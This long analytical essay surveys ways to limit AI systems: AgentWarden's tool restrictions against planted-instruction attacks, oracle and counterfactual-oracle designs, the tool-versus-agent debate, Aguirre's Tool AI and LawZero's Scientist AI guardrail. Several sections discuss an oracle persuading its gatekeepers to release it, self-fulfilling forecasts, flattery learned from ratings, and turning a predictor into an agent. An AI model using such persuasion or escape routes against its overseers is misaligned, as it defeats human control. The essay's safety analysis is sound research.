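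AgentWarden also checks each tool call before it runs. In a test with 400 ordinary tasks and 100 attacks, it blocked all 70 attempts to run a shell command and all eight attempts to start another agent. For summaries, it reduced the number of available tools from 15 to 4.

Blocking every shell command is effective, but it also interferes with ordinary work. AgentWarden blocked 117 calls in total but stopped only 38 of the attacks this way. Unless those attacks made several calls each, many of the blocked calls must have come from ordinary tasks. Sidik and Rokach count about 22 harmless attempts to write a file among the blocked calls. An agent is also much less useful to a programmer if it can write a program but can't run it to test it.

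On AgentDojo, the standard test with planted instructions, AgentWarden made almost no difference. Attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without it and 88.9% with it, or about 13 fewer successes in 949 attempts. The share of ordinary tasks completed dropped from 90.7% to 89.7%, a difference of one task out of 97.

Sidik and Rokach say this is because the attacks arrive in the text that tools return, while AgentWarden controls the calls an agent makes. But planted text can do harm only if the agent makes a call, so a more likely reason is that the attackers used ordinary tools that AgentWarden allowed, such as those for sending a message or making a payment. AgenTRIM, which also checks whether a risky call fits the user's task, did much better on the same test, though with a different model.

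AgentWarden was also supposed to learn from experience which tools each kind of task needs. Its training rewarded it for finishing tasks and for offering few tools that went unused, but in realistic tests it offered the same single tool, a memory search, for every task. The system detected this and went back to human-written rules. In a test of 100 tasks, those rules reduced the average number of tools from 13 to 5.8, and the learned policy lowered it only to 4.5.

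None of the six types includes a tool for deleting email, so restrictions like these would have suited what Yue asked for. But someone who wants OpenClaw to clear an inbox while they sleep needs an agent that can remove messages. A cap on deletions, or a folder from which deleted messages can be recovered, would protect that person better than a shorter list of tools.

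## Oracle AI and tool AI, systems that answer but do not act

An oracle AI would only answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers. The proposal is much older than Claude Code and OpenClaw, whose users choose which actions to allow. Its proponents had in mind machines far more intelligent than any person, so they couldn't test the idea, and the case for it rests mostly on argument.

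Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They think an oracle could be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous.

### Why an oracle might be safer

An oracle has no robots, factories or bank accounts, so it can do harm only through a person who reads an answer and acts on it. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, considers this confinement worthwhile even if it is imperfect, because a superintelligent system with access to manufacturing could do damage in far more ways.

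He also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify. If libertarians, communists and religious groups each built an autonomous AI, each would want it to act on their own values. But they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately, so its designers would not have to settle which values are right before building it.

This argument is persuasive for questions with short factual answers, such as where the next earthquake will strike. It is weaker for a question like "how can we reduce crime?" An accurate answer could leave out a plan's effects on people's privacy, and rival groups would disagree about whether that omission mattered.

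People can also check an oracle's answers before relying on them. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given time, and then testing a random sample of the answers. The testers have to choose the sample after the oracle has answered, so that it can't predict which answers they will check. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers all prove correct, the error rate is probably below about 0.3%. But if an oracle gave a dangerous answer only once in 10,000 questions, the sample would have a 90% chance of containing none.

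### Dangers in the answers

An oracle that understood its readers well could persuade them to do almost anything, including giving it more power. Armstrong cites an informal game in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, played a confined AI and talked three of five human gatekeepers into releasing him. Five games with a $10 prize are weak evidence of what would happen in a real laboratory, but an oracle could be more persuasive than a human.

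A second danger can arise even if an oracle never persuades anyone of anything. An economy could come to depend on the oracle so heavily that nobody would dare to use a working off switch, whatever the oracle did, because the disruption would be too great.

An oracle's goal may cause trouble even if it is only to give accurate answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable. It could do this through a self-fulfilling prophecy, an answer that comes true because people believe it.

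Suppose a regulator asks whether a bank will fail this year, and the oracle earns one point if it is right. In this invented example, the bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody reads the answer. If depositors read that it will fail, they withdraw their money:

| Answer | Chance the bank fails after people read it | Chance the answer is right if read | Chance the answer is right if unread |
|---|---|---|---|
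| "It will fail" | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| "It will survive" | 8% | 92% | 90% |

The first answer earns more points on average, so an oracle that maximised its score would choose it and ruin a bank that would probably have survived. This could happen without any lying or hostility towards the bank. The later Scientist AI proposal responds to this problem by trying to build a predictor without goals. Armstrong instead tried to change what an oracle can answer and when it earns a reward.

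### Limiting the answer to a few bits

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe two oracle designs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it.

A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that people wrote beforehand. If the list has n answers, each choice conveys at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for a choice between yes and no and five bits for a choice among 32 answers, because 2⁵ = 32. A sentence of 100 letters and spaces could carry up to about 475 bits, which leaves far more room for a persuasive message. FIDES limits how much information its planner can get from an email in the same way.

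The bits add up over many questions. After 95 choices from the list of 32, the oracle could have conveyed as much information as that one sentence. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the reward to be episodic, meaning it depends only on the current answer, so the oracle gains nothing from what happens after later questions.

Splitting up a large question can be risky for a similar reason. Suppose people consider five-bit answers safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If they can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second, this is no more dangerous than asking two separate questions. If they can only judge the two halves together, the oracles could each supply part of a harmful message and both benefit. Even if each half has only 32 possible answers, all safe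 on their own, some of the 1,024 combinations may be unsafe.

A short list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers, since the oracle that ruined the bank conveyed only one bit. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. An oracle could safely pick which of 32 bridges has the worst hidden corrosion, because the steel won't corrode faster when someone reads the result. Asking it which of 32 shares will rise most is a poor use, because investors may buy whichever it names.

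Some useful questions, such as which research project to fund, have no obvious right answer. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong imagines asking an oracle to choose among a million AI safety projects. The funders would back the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. After a year, they would reward the oracle if its choice had done better.

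If a project costs £1 million a year, each answer requires another £1 million to fund the random project used for comparison, although that project may also produce something useful. The oracle's choice conveys almost 20 bits, almost four times the five-bit limit in the earlier example. The oracle's reward depends on the funders' judgement, so it favours the team whose work will impress them most, which may not be the team that does the best work.

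### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle can give longer answers because it gets no reward for influencing readers. Occasionally, a random event erases its answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system keeps a copy, later compares it with what happened, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

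Suppose the question is about a quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle answers o. Let ε be the probability of an erasure. In the erased cases, the score is −(F − o)², so a larger error earns a lower score. If F has mean m and variance V when nobody reads the answer, the expected reward is

ε · [−V − (m − o)²] + (1 − ε) · 0

The first term covers the case where nobody reads the answer o, so o can't affect m or V. The second term covers the case where people read o, and it is zero whatever o makes them do. The oracle can therefore raise its reward only by reducing (m − o)², and its best answer is o = m, an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

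In the bank example, "it will survive" is right in 90% of erased cases and "it will fail" in 10%. If one answer in 100 is erased, the expected rewards for these two answers are 0.009 and 0.001 points. Starting a bank run would not increase either expected reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly in cases where its forecast was erased before anyone read it, but its published forecasts stayed wrong because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read them.

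An oracle scored on its published forecasts could avoid that error by finding a number that makes itself true:

x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 · x, so x = 10.5

A forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, but only because the oracle's answer had determined the company's profit. The counterfactual oracle gives up accuracy about the actual future to avoid having that influence.

It is safe only if the automatic judge is impossible to manipulate, since the oracle can now earn a reward only through the judge's verdict. People must also not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. If the first oracle anticipates this, it will predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and that answer may influence events.

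### Questions a counterfactual oracle can't serve

Someone has to find out the correct answer when the oracle's answer is erased, or the oracle has no incentive to be accurate when its answer is read. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if doctors will actually try the treatment after an answer is erased. If the question is about the climate in 50 years, the automatic system could not score the answer until 50 years had passed.

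The oracle also can't tell people what will happen if they follow its advice, because it forecasts what would happen if nobody received any. People can't discuss a vague question with it until they agree on what the question means. *Contest* presents these limits as a tradeoff of both designs, which rule out long discussions and many of the questions people would most like to ask.

The oracle also learns slowly. With one erasure in 100, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. No real answers are lost, but the forecasts are only as good as the system's model of a world where nobody reads them.

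The design works well for warnings. Suppose an oracle predicts that a flood will kill 200 people, and the town reads this and evacuates. The forecast turns out to be wrong because the warning worked. An oracle scored on the accuracy of its published forecasts would have been rewarded for wording the warning so that nobody left.

The counterfactual oracle can also save people work. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best questions asked what people would have achieved if they had done a job themselves. Wei Dai, who won that part of the contest, suggested asking an oracle to predict the best posts on a research forum over some future period. If a project takes a team a month and one answer in 100 is erased, the team spends a month doing one project itself and gets the results of the other 99 from the oracle.

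But a long written answer brings back some of the danger. One reader asked what would happen if another AI had written some of the predicted posts to manipulate people. The oracle would then reproduce the manipulation, because it is rewarded only for accurate prediction. Dai suggested having the oracle predict a more secure, private forum, which helps only if the forum's members can keep such writing out.

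### A planner that leaves the plan to people

Both designs assume that an oracle has a goal and that people must keep that goal from causing harm. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that a highly capable AI needed a goal. He criticised the institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent.

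Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Drivers who dislike the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the software has no goal that tricking them would serve. In his argument, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool displays it with its likely consequences and the main alternatives.

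Karnofsky thought programmers could almost always separate the steps, because nearly all existing software worked that way. A tool that lacked data would explain what it needed and why, rather than collect the data itself. People could even use a tool to work out how to build a safe agent.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky classed tool AI as a kind of oracle that plans but doesn't modify itself. On this view, tool AI doesn't avoid the safety problem, because nobody knows how to build a safe oracle either. He had argued earlier that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, including which information to look for and which calculations to run.

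Yudkowsky also considered Google Maps a misleading comparison. The algorithm that won the million-dollar Netflix Prize for recommending films blended 107 others, and it would be much harder to find out why it had made a particular recommendation. He was right about that, and nobody can inspect a large language model's reasons as easily as a driver can see on the map whether a route goes through a lake.

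Armstrong's main objection in *Tools versus agents* is that a user who can't follow the calculation has to rely on the summary. A powerful plan for curing diseases would be a long series of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and writing to a politician, and few readers could tell where they led. If the programmers define a good summary as one that people will later approve of, a plan that changes what people approve of could rank highest.

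Much depends on how the tool scores its plans. Suppose plan X would produce 100 units of benefit if adopted, but officials would adopt it only 20% of the time. Plan Y would produce 60 units if adopted, and is attractive enough that officials would adopt it 90% of the time.

| Plan | Score if carried out | Score if merely shown to officials |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Y | 60 | 0.9 × 60 = 54 |

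Karnofsky's tool ranks plans by what they would achieve, so making a plan more appealing would not raise its rank. Armstrong's criticism applies to a system that favours whatever plan people find hardest to refuse. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice because developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings partly measure how appealing an answer is.

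Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than a free agent, and preferred to work on oracles. That seems too pessimistic about tools with limited capabilities. A planner that can't predict how readers will react to its plans can't exploit those reactions, and the readers can still reject a plan.

### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in a 2016 essay that people would build agents even if tools were safe, because agents would be better. An agent saves the time that people would spend carrying out a tool's advice. It can also learn more, because it chooses what to try and sees the result.

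Choosing which tests to run can help a system learn faster. Suppose one of 1,024 components in a chain has failed, and a test at any point shows whether the fault lies before or after it. If a system tests the midpoint each time, it halves the possibilities and finds the fault in ten tests. A system that only received the results of randomly chosen tests would usually need many more.

But a tool could recommend the same ten tests and have a technician carry them out. If each test takes five minutes, the tool finds the fault using the same information, and the technician spends 50 minutes. In cases like this, Branwen's point about learning adds nothing to his point about labour. It adds more when a system needs thousands of quick trials, because no technician can run 10,000 experiments overnight.

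An AI system that only gives answers is less convenient when people must act on many separate answers. A government choosing where to build a hospital needs one answer and then years of work by people, so it loses little by using an oracle that can't act. A firm that uses a tool AI to answer 2,000 emails loses more, because someone has to send each reply.

Steven Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, accepted that agents would be more useful but still favored research on oracles. He argued that however powerful a safe AI becomes, someone will always be tempted to build a more powerful and less safe one, so society must eventually agree on a stopping point, and he thought oracles were a good one. The rule that an advanced AI may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen" is simple, and outside auditors might be able to check it, whereas a limit on an agent's impact would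 be much vaguer. He also expected that turning an oracle into a dangerous agent would take more technical work than removing the restraints from a safe agent.

Readers replied that no clear border separates the narrow AI Byrnes would allow from the general AI he would restrict, and that keeping a person involved is too slow where speed matters, as in high-frequency trading. Byrnes added in 2022 that the post was old, contained some errors and didn't reflect his current thinking.

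### What happened to chatbots

The first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022, was close to Karnofsky's description of tool AI. It could write a plan or a program, but the user had to carry it out. OpenAI and its competitors then connected their models to web browsers, email and code. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) notes that major companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

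Branwen's prediction about labour has held up well. OpenClaw users valued it because it acted without waiting for them, and many Claude Code users turned off approvals that kept them involved. Karnofsky had imagined a similar change, in which people would gradually let a tool skip human review of data-collection steps that had proved reliable. Each relaxation may be sensible, but enough of them turn the tool into an agent.

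The prediction about learning also looks right for programming. With a chatbot that only answers, a programmer has to run the code and copy back the error message, but a coding agent can run the tests and correct its own mistake. If a repair takes six exchanges with the chatbot and each takes two minutes, the programmer spends 12 minutes on them.

Karnofsky was right, however, that developers could separate a system's answers from its actions, which his critics had doubted. Developers built systems with very broad abilities that only gave answers. The same language model can reply in a chat window or run commands on a computer, depending largely on the ordinary software around it. Lockdown Mode relies on this separation, which lets OpenAI remove an action from ChatGPT without retraining the model.

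This also makes the limit easy to undo, since it lasts only as long as whoever controls the surrounding software wants it to. Byrnes hoped for a high technical barrier between oracles and agents, but a programmer with access to a model can connect it to a tool in an afternoon.

The old worries about an AI's answers also remain. Even a chatbot without tools can give bad advice because of text planted in a document, as with the buyer comparing suppliers' quotes. Today's systems pose this problem without the superintelligence that Armstrong and his colleagues assumed.

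### Guaranteeing the scope of action

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, bases a public policy proposal on the case for tools. He identifies three properties that together would let AI replace people wholesale: high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to stop anyone from building a system that matches or exceeds top human ability in all three. Any other system can count as what he calls Tool AI, although systems that combine two of the properties would need careful management.

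This resembles Meta's Rule of Two, but it is harder to apply because autonomy, generality and intelligence come in degrees. A product can gain a little of each with every update and eventually exceed the limit without anyone clearly deciding that it should.

Aguirre's Tool AI, described in the chapter *Engineering the future* of Keep The Future Human, includes not only passive oracles but also superhuman systems for one job and general systems with human-level ability. Under his proposal, people must be closely involved in what these systems do and make the important decisions themselves. A system that acts on its own to any extent must come with guarantees that limit what it can do.

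Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as regulators expect for other dangerous technologies. Testing alone can't easily establish that probability. To show with 95% confidence that an agent oversteps its limits less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

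Aguirre therefore hopes for mathematical proof. Programmers would write software and prove that it has a stated property, such as that a person can always shut it down. They can already do this for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre expects AI to help them do it for much more complex programs, such as the software wrapped around a model, and perhaps for AI systems themselves. He calls this "a very ambitious program".

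To make companies comply, he proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, with checks built into the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless. Makers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability. These liability rules would partly offset the economic incentive Branwen describes, since an agent that saves £1,000 of labour is a poor investment if it adds £2,000 in expected damages.

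Aguirre admits that the limits would delay cures for diseases. He argues that humanity can wait until it knows how to build more powerful systems safely and still get nearly all of the benefits, but it may not be able to reverse a disastrous mistake. This argument is strong for humanity as a whole but weaker for someone whose illness will kill them during the wait.

The most serious difficulty with the guarantees is deciding what to prove. Better AI provers can help find a proof, but someone still has to define the property exactly. A shop can specify that its agent may not refund more than £30, and ordinary software can enforce that limit. But no one has an exact definition of misleading a customer, undermining an election or making people dependent, so a general-purpose system can do a great deal of harm without breaking a guarantee that covers only definable actions. Developers could narrow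 the system until they can define every harmful action it might take, but it may then no longer be general enough to provide the benefits that Aguirre promises.

A guarantee about what an oracle can do does not cover what people do with its answers. A developer might one day prove that a system can only display text on a screen, and the proof would still hold if the text persuaded a minister to start a war. Aguirre relies on human involvement to deal with what the guarantees miss. People would presumably read advice about a war more carefully than a routine command, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though nothing in those commands was designed to persuade them.

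## Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

Armstrong and O'Rorke assumed that an oracle would have a goal, and tried to stop that goal from influencing its answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues later proposed training a system that never acquires a goal, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They call it Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who only wants to understand the world. They want people to use it for research and to check what other AI systems are about to do.

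### A world model and an inference machine

Scientist AI has two parts. The first, the world model, proposes theories that could explain a set of observations. Each theory describes causes and effects in logical statements, and gets a weight from Bayes' rule:

weight ∝ prior × likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observations if the theory is true. The prior favours simple theories because it halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore has 1/1,024 of the rival's prior, and its likelihood must be 1,024 times as high for the two to end up equally probable.

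The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Ideally it would average the predictions of every theory according to their weights. Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the average.

Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works can be much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but no computer can work out perfect play. A program can still use the rules to generate as many practice games as it needs. The inference machine would similarly learn from examples that the world model generates.

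### Explaining people instead of imitating them

Developers first train a language model to continue text that people wrote. People write to persuade and deceive as well as to inform, so the model may learn to persuade and deceive too. Developers then usually reward it for answers that people rate highly, which can teach it to flatter the raters.

If someone asks whether their new restaurant will survive its first year, Scientist AI is supposed to estimate the restaurant's actual chances. A model that only imitates people would answer as people do, and one trained on ratings might give the answer the owner hopes for.

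Bengio launched LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, to build the system. LawZero's overview, *The Scientist AI* by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, proposes attaching a source to each claim in the training text, a step called contextualisation. If the internet filled up with pages saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model trained on them would become more likely to output that claim. LawZero's data would record only that certain people had written it, and the predictor would have to infer separately whether it was true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes an exception for direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven mathematical results, which enter the data as facts.

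The other main requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause. Developers score its probabilities against a fixed set of data. They also can't choose between two versions by releasing both and comparing their effects, because that would favour a version that steers events. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of an action, including publishing its own answer.

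### Which parts of agency are missing

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals and affordances, and argue that an AI system needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but its training is meant to prevent goals, and its affordances are minimal because it can only output probabilities. For any consistent question, the data and the prior determine one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer based on its effects.

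Scientist AI also keeps no memory from one question to the next. An agent that wanted to gain power over several months would need to remember what it was doing.

A programmer can check the limits on output and memory by reading the software around the model, but it is harder to check that a neural network has no goals, because that depends on what happened inside it during training. Scientist AI is therefore only partly a deliberate limit of the kind a read-only login provides. Bengio and colleagues restrict both goals and affordances so that one restriction still helps if the other fails.

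### Blocking an action that one theory says is dangerous

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action causes harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch.

Suppose, in an invented case, that the patch is for a shop's website and there are two theories about what is wrong with the site. The database theory takes two more bits to write down, so its prior is a quarter of the other's, but it explains the error logs slightly better:

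| | Fault in the web page | Fault in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Relative prior | 4 | 1 |
| Probability of seeing these error logs | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Prior × likelihood | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Weight | 75% | 25% |
| Chance that the patch corrupts customer records | 1% | 40% |

The average risk is

0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 40% = 10.75%

With a threshold of 5%, a guardrail that used only the likelier theory would allow the patch, while one that averaged the theories' predictions would block it. In 100 cases like this, the shop should expect the patch to corrupt about 11 databases, but the likelier theory alone predicts one. Bengio and colleagues warn that ordinary training can produce this kind of overconfidence, because a model that uses only one of several equally good explanations scores as well as one that uses them all.

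Averaging can also give the lower figure. If the database theory had a weight of 75%, the average would be about 30%, less than the 40% that theory alone predicts. The caution comes from combining the average with a low threshold, because a weight of only about 10% on the database theory is then enough to block the patch.

The guardrail would treat unclear instructions the same way. A rule against sharing customer data, for instance, may or may not cover an anonymised sample. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a stricter version, which blocks an action if it is harmful under even one reasonable interpretation of the safety rules.

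The shop may still use the patch after testing it. Suppose it tries the patch on copies of the database, and each trial has the same risk of corruption as a real installation. Two trials without corruption reduce the average risk to about 5.3%, and a third reduces it to 3.7%, so the guardrail would then allow the patch. In that case, the main drawback of the block is the delay.

### What a stricter threshold costs

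Imagine that an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the guardrail's estimates are well calibrated, so that one in five of the actions it rates at 20% really is harmful:

| Estimated chance of harm | Actions | Harmful actions expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 60 | 0.6 |
| 4% | 25 | 1 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 |

The threshold determines how many of each kind get through:

| Block at or above | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions allowed |
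|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 6 | 34 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 6.6 | 93.4 | 0.9 |

Lowering the threshold from 10% to 2% blocks 24 more harmless actions to stop one more harmful one. Lowering it again to 0.5% blocks 99 harmless actions for each extra harmful one. If a harmless action is worth £100, that last step costs £9,900 for each harm it prevents. That could be worth paying to prevent a leak of medical records but not a broken web page.

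LawZero's current design measures risk differently. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer (p₁) with the probability if it withholds the answer (p₀). The system withholds the answer when

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

where α is the threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but estimates a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no prediction. If the risk without an answer were 1%, which is an assumption, answering would multiply the odds of harm by 42.

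This measure is sensitive to rare disasters. Raising a risk from one in a million to one in 10,000 counts about as much as raising it from 1% to 50%, because both multiply the odds by roughly 100.

The rule can still allow a series of small increases. If 50 answers each raise the left-hand side by 0.1, each stays below a threshold of 0.2, but the odds of harm rise 148-fold if the effects add up. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave methods for limiting the total to future work. Their rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be wrong for a system that advises an ambulance crew.

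Finally, people have to specify what counts as harm. If they list injuries and data loss but omit discrimination, the guardrail will allow a discriminatory hiring decision even if it predicts the result accurately.

### A proof that depends on two unknown numbers

Training could accidentally produce a predictor that hides danger by consistently underestimating it. The 2026 paper proves an upper limit on the probability of this:

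probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised, untrained predictors were sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof is only a few lines long, but showing that R and C are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm, and R to be small because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors.

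They illustrate this with a mental-health chatbot's guardrail, which would have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure shouldn't be very reassuring, because a single false belief, such as that flattery is always harmless, could cause thousands of these errors together.

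The proof also does not show that the training data contain enough information to recognise a particular danger. A completely honest predictor could therefore approve a harmful action if nothing in its data indicated the danger.

Researchers could test the claim about R by looking for dangerous predictors among many with similar training scores. Finding a lot of them would refute it, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the dangerous ones could be too rare to turn up in a search.

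### What LawZero has shown so far

LawZero has money and computing power but has reported little evidence that the system works. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's main components at scale.

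Fornasiere and colleagues say they are evaluating each component at increasing scales, but they give no results. The 2026 paper sets requirements for contextualisation but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. None of these accounts reports how many harmful actions a Scientist AI guardrail catches or how many harmless ones it blocks. Anthropic has published both kinds of figure for Claude Code's auto mode, which also uses one AI model to check another's actions.

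In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to start with a much simpler version, an existing language model adapted as a guardrail. They would then train a full Scientist AI from scratch so that it wouldn't inherit the habits of a model that imitates people. The 2026 paper suggests that fine-tuning an ordinary model with the new method could provide evidence of whether the method improves safety and reasoning. That experiment would be more informative than refining the proof further, because it would also show how much useful work the guardrail blocks.

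Until those results exist, it makes sense to treat the predictor as one safeguard alongside independent verification and operational controls, as *AI Safety* does.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to Scientist AI could write a program that repeatedly queries it for the next action an agent would take to achieve some goal, carries out that action and includes the result in the next query. The program would supply the goal, memory and ability to act that the predictor lacks.

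Bengio and colleagues accept this. They would use a second copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous questions, and they also call for security measures and laws. Fornasiere and colleagues would stop public users from asking any questions about how agents behave. That would close the most obvious route, but it would also rule out many innocent questions, such as how a competitor might respond to a price cut.

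The 2026 paper allows developers to build agents around the predictor, provided that each agent's goals are in ordinary code that people can inspect and the guardrail checks its actions. A goal in readable code is easier to find than one hidden in a neural network. But the safety proof doesn't cover these agents, and someone who obtains a copy of the predictor can leave out the guardrail.

### The cost of considering every theory

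Exact averaging is impossible for most real questions. If a question leaves 30 yes-or-no facts unstated, there are more than a billion combinations to consider. Bengio and colleagues would do most of the computation once, by training the neural network to estimate the average quickly. For difficult questions, the network could spend extra time generating explanations before it answered.

Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would bring the estimates closer to the correct probabilities. By 2025, however, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to generate. Bengio and colleagues also say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, so checking every action of a powerful agent could take as much computing power as running the agent.

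Limited computing power can also make the guardrail less cautious. If training never found the database theory, the estimated risk of the shop's patch would be 1%, and the guardrail would allow it. Bengio and colleagues would give the system all existing human scientific theories to reduce such omissions, but they admit that it could still miss a better theory. They would also use a more cautious threshold when the estimate is uncertain, though this works only if the system detects the uncertainty.

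### Forecasts that change what happens

Suppose people read a forecast of a petrol shortage. If it puts the chance at 5%, they buy as usual and the actual chance is 5%. If it puts the chance at 90%, they rush to fill their tanks and the actual chance becomes 90%. Both forecasts are accurate once people have read them, so we can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

Bengio and colleagues would first ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, as Armstrong and O'Rorke did with the counterfactual oracle. In the 2026 design, the predictor instead estimates the effects of publishing each possible forecast. If several would come true, ordinary software chooses among them by a rule that people can inspect. For example, if the rule is to prefer the forecast with less risk of harm, the software would publish the 5% forecast.

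This still influences the world, but people can see and change the rule that determines how. It also requires the predictor to estimate correctly what would happen after forecasts that nobody publishes, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

### Whether it would be useful enough

Like an oracle, Scientist AI leaves someone else to carry out the work. Bengio and colleagues argue that much of the value of advanced AI lies in science, where a predictor can propose theories and identify the experiment that would best distinguish between them. People could then run the experiment and add the result to the data. This arrangement suits a two-year drug trial better than debugging, where an agent can run its own tests.

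If Scientist AI were used as a guardrail, agents could do that work themselves. Users would keep most of the agents' speed, but the agents could have their own goals, and safety would depend on the predictor detecting harmful actions in time. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed on whether this would be enough against a powerful agent that hides its intentions.

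## Competitive pressure to drop the limits

Like most limited systems, Scientist AI would have to compete with agents that carry out the work themselves. Gwern Branwen expected agents to win because they save people labour. If he was right, a company might drop a limit simply because its competitors had, even if the limit's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Some users have already chosen to give up limits by turning off Claude Code's checks or giving OpenClaw wide access. But this covers only two products, and OpenClaw's users were unusually adventurous, so these cases are weak evidence about agents in general.

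### More tools that act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides a broader measure, covering 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and come in bundles called servers. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Human reviewers agreed with 81% of these labels.

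Stein estimated use by counting monthly downloads from two public software registries, which covered 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies.

Most of the rise came from tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. These general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of their downloads involved tools that act. General-purpose tools make least privilege much harder to apply. A company can allow a tool that reads invoices and block one that makes bank transfers, but an agent with a browser can do both on the bank's website. The number of servers with specialised payment tools also rose, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

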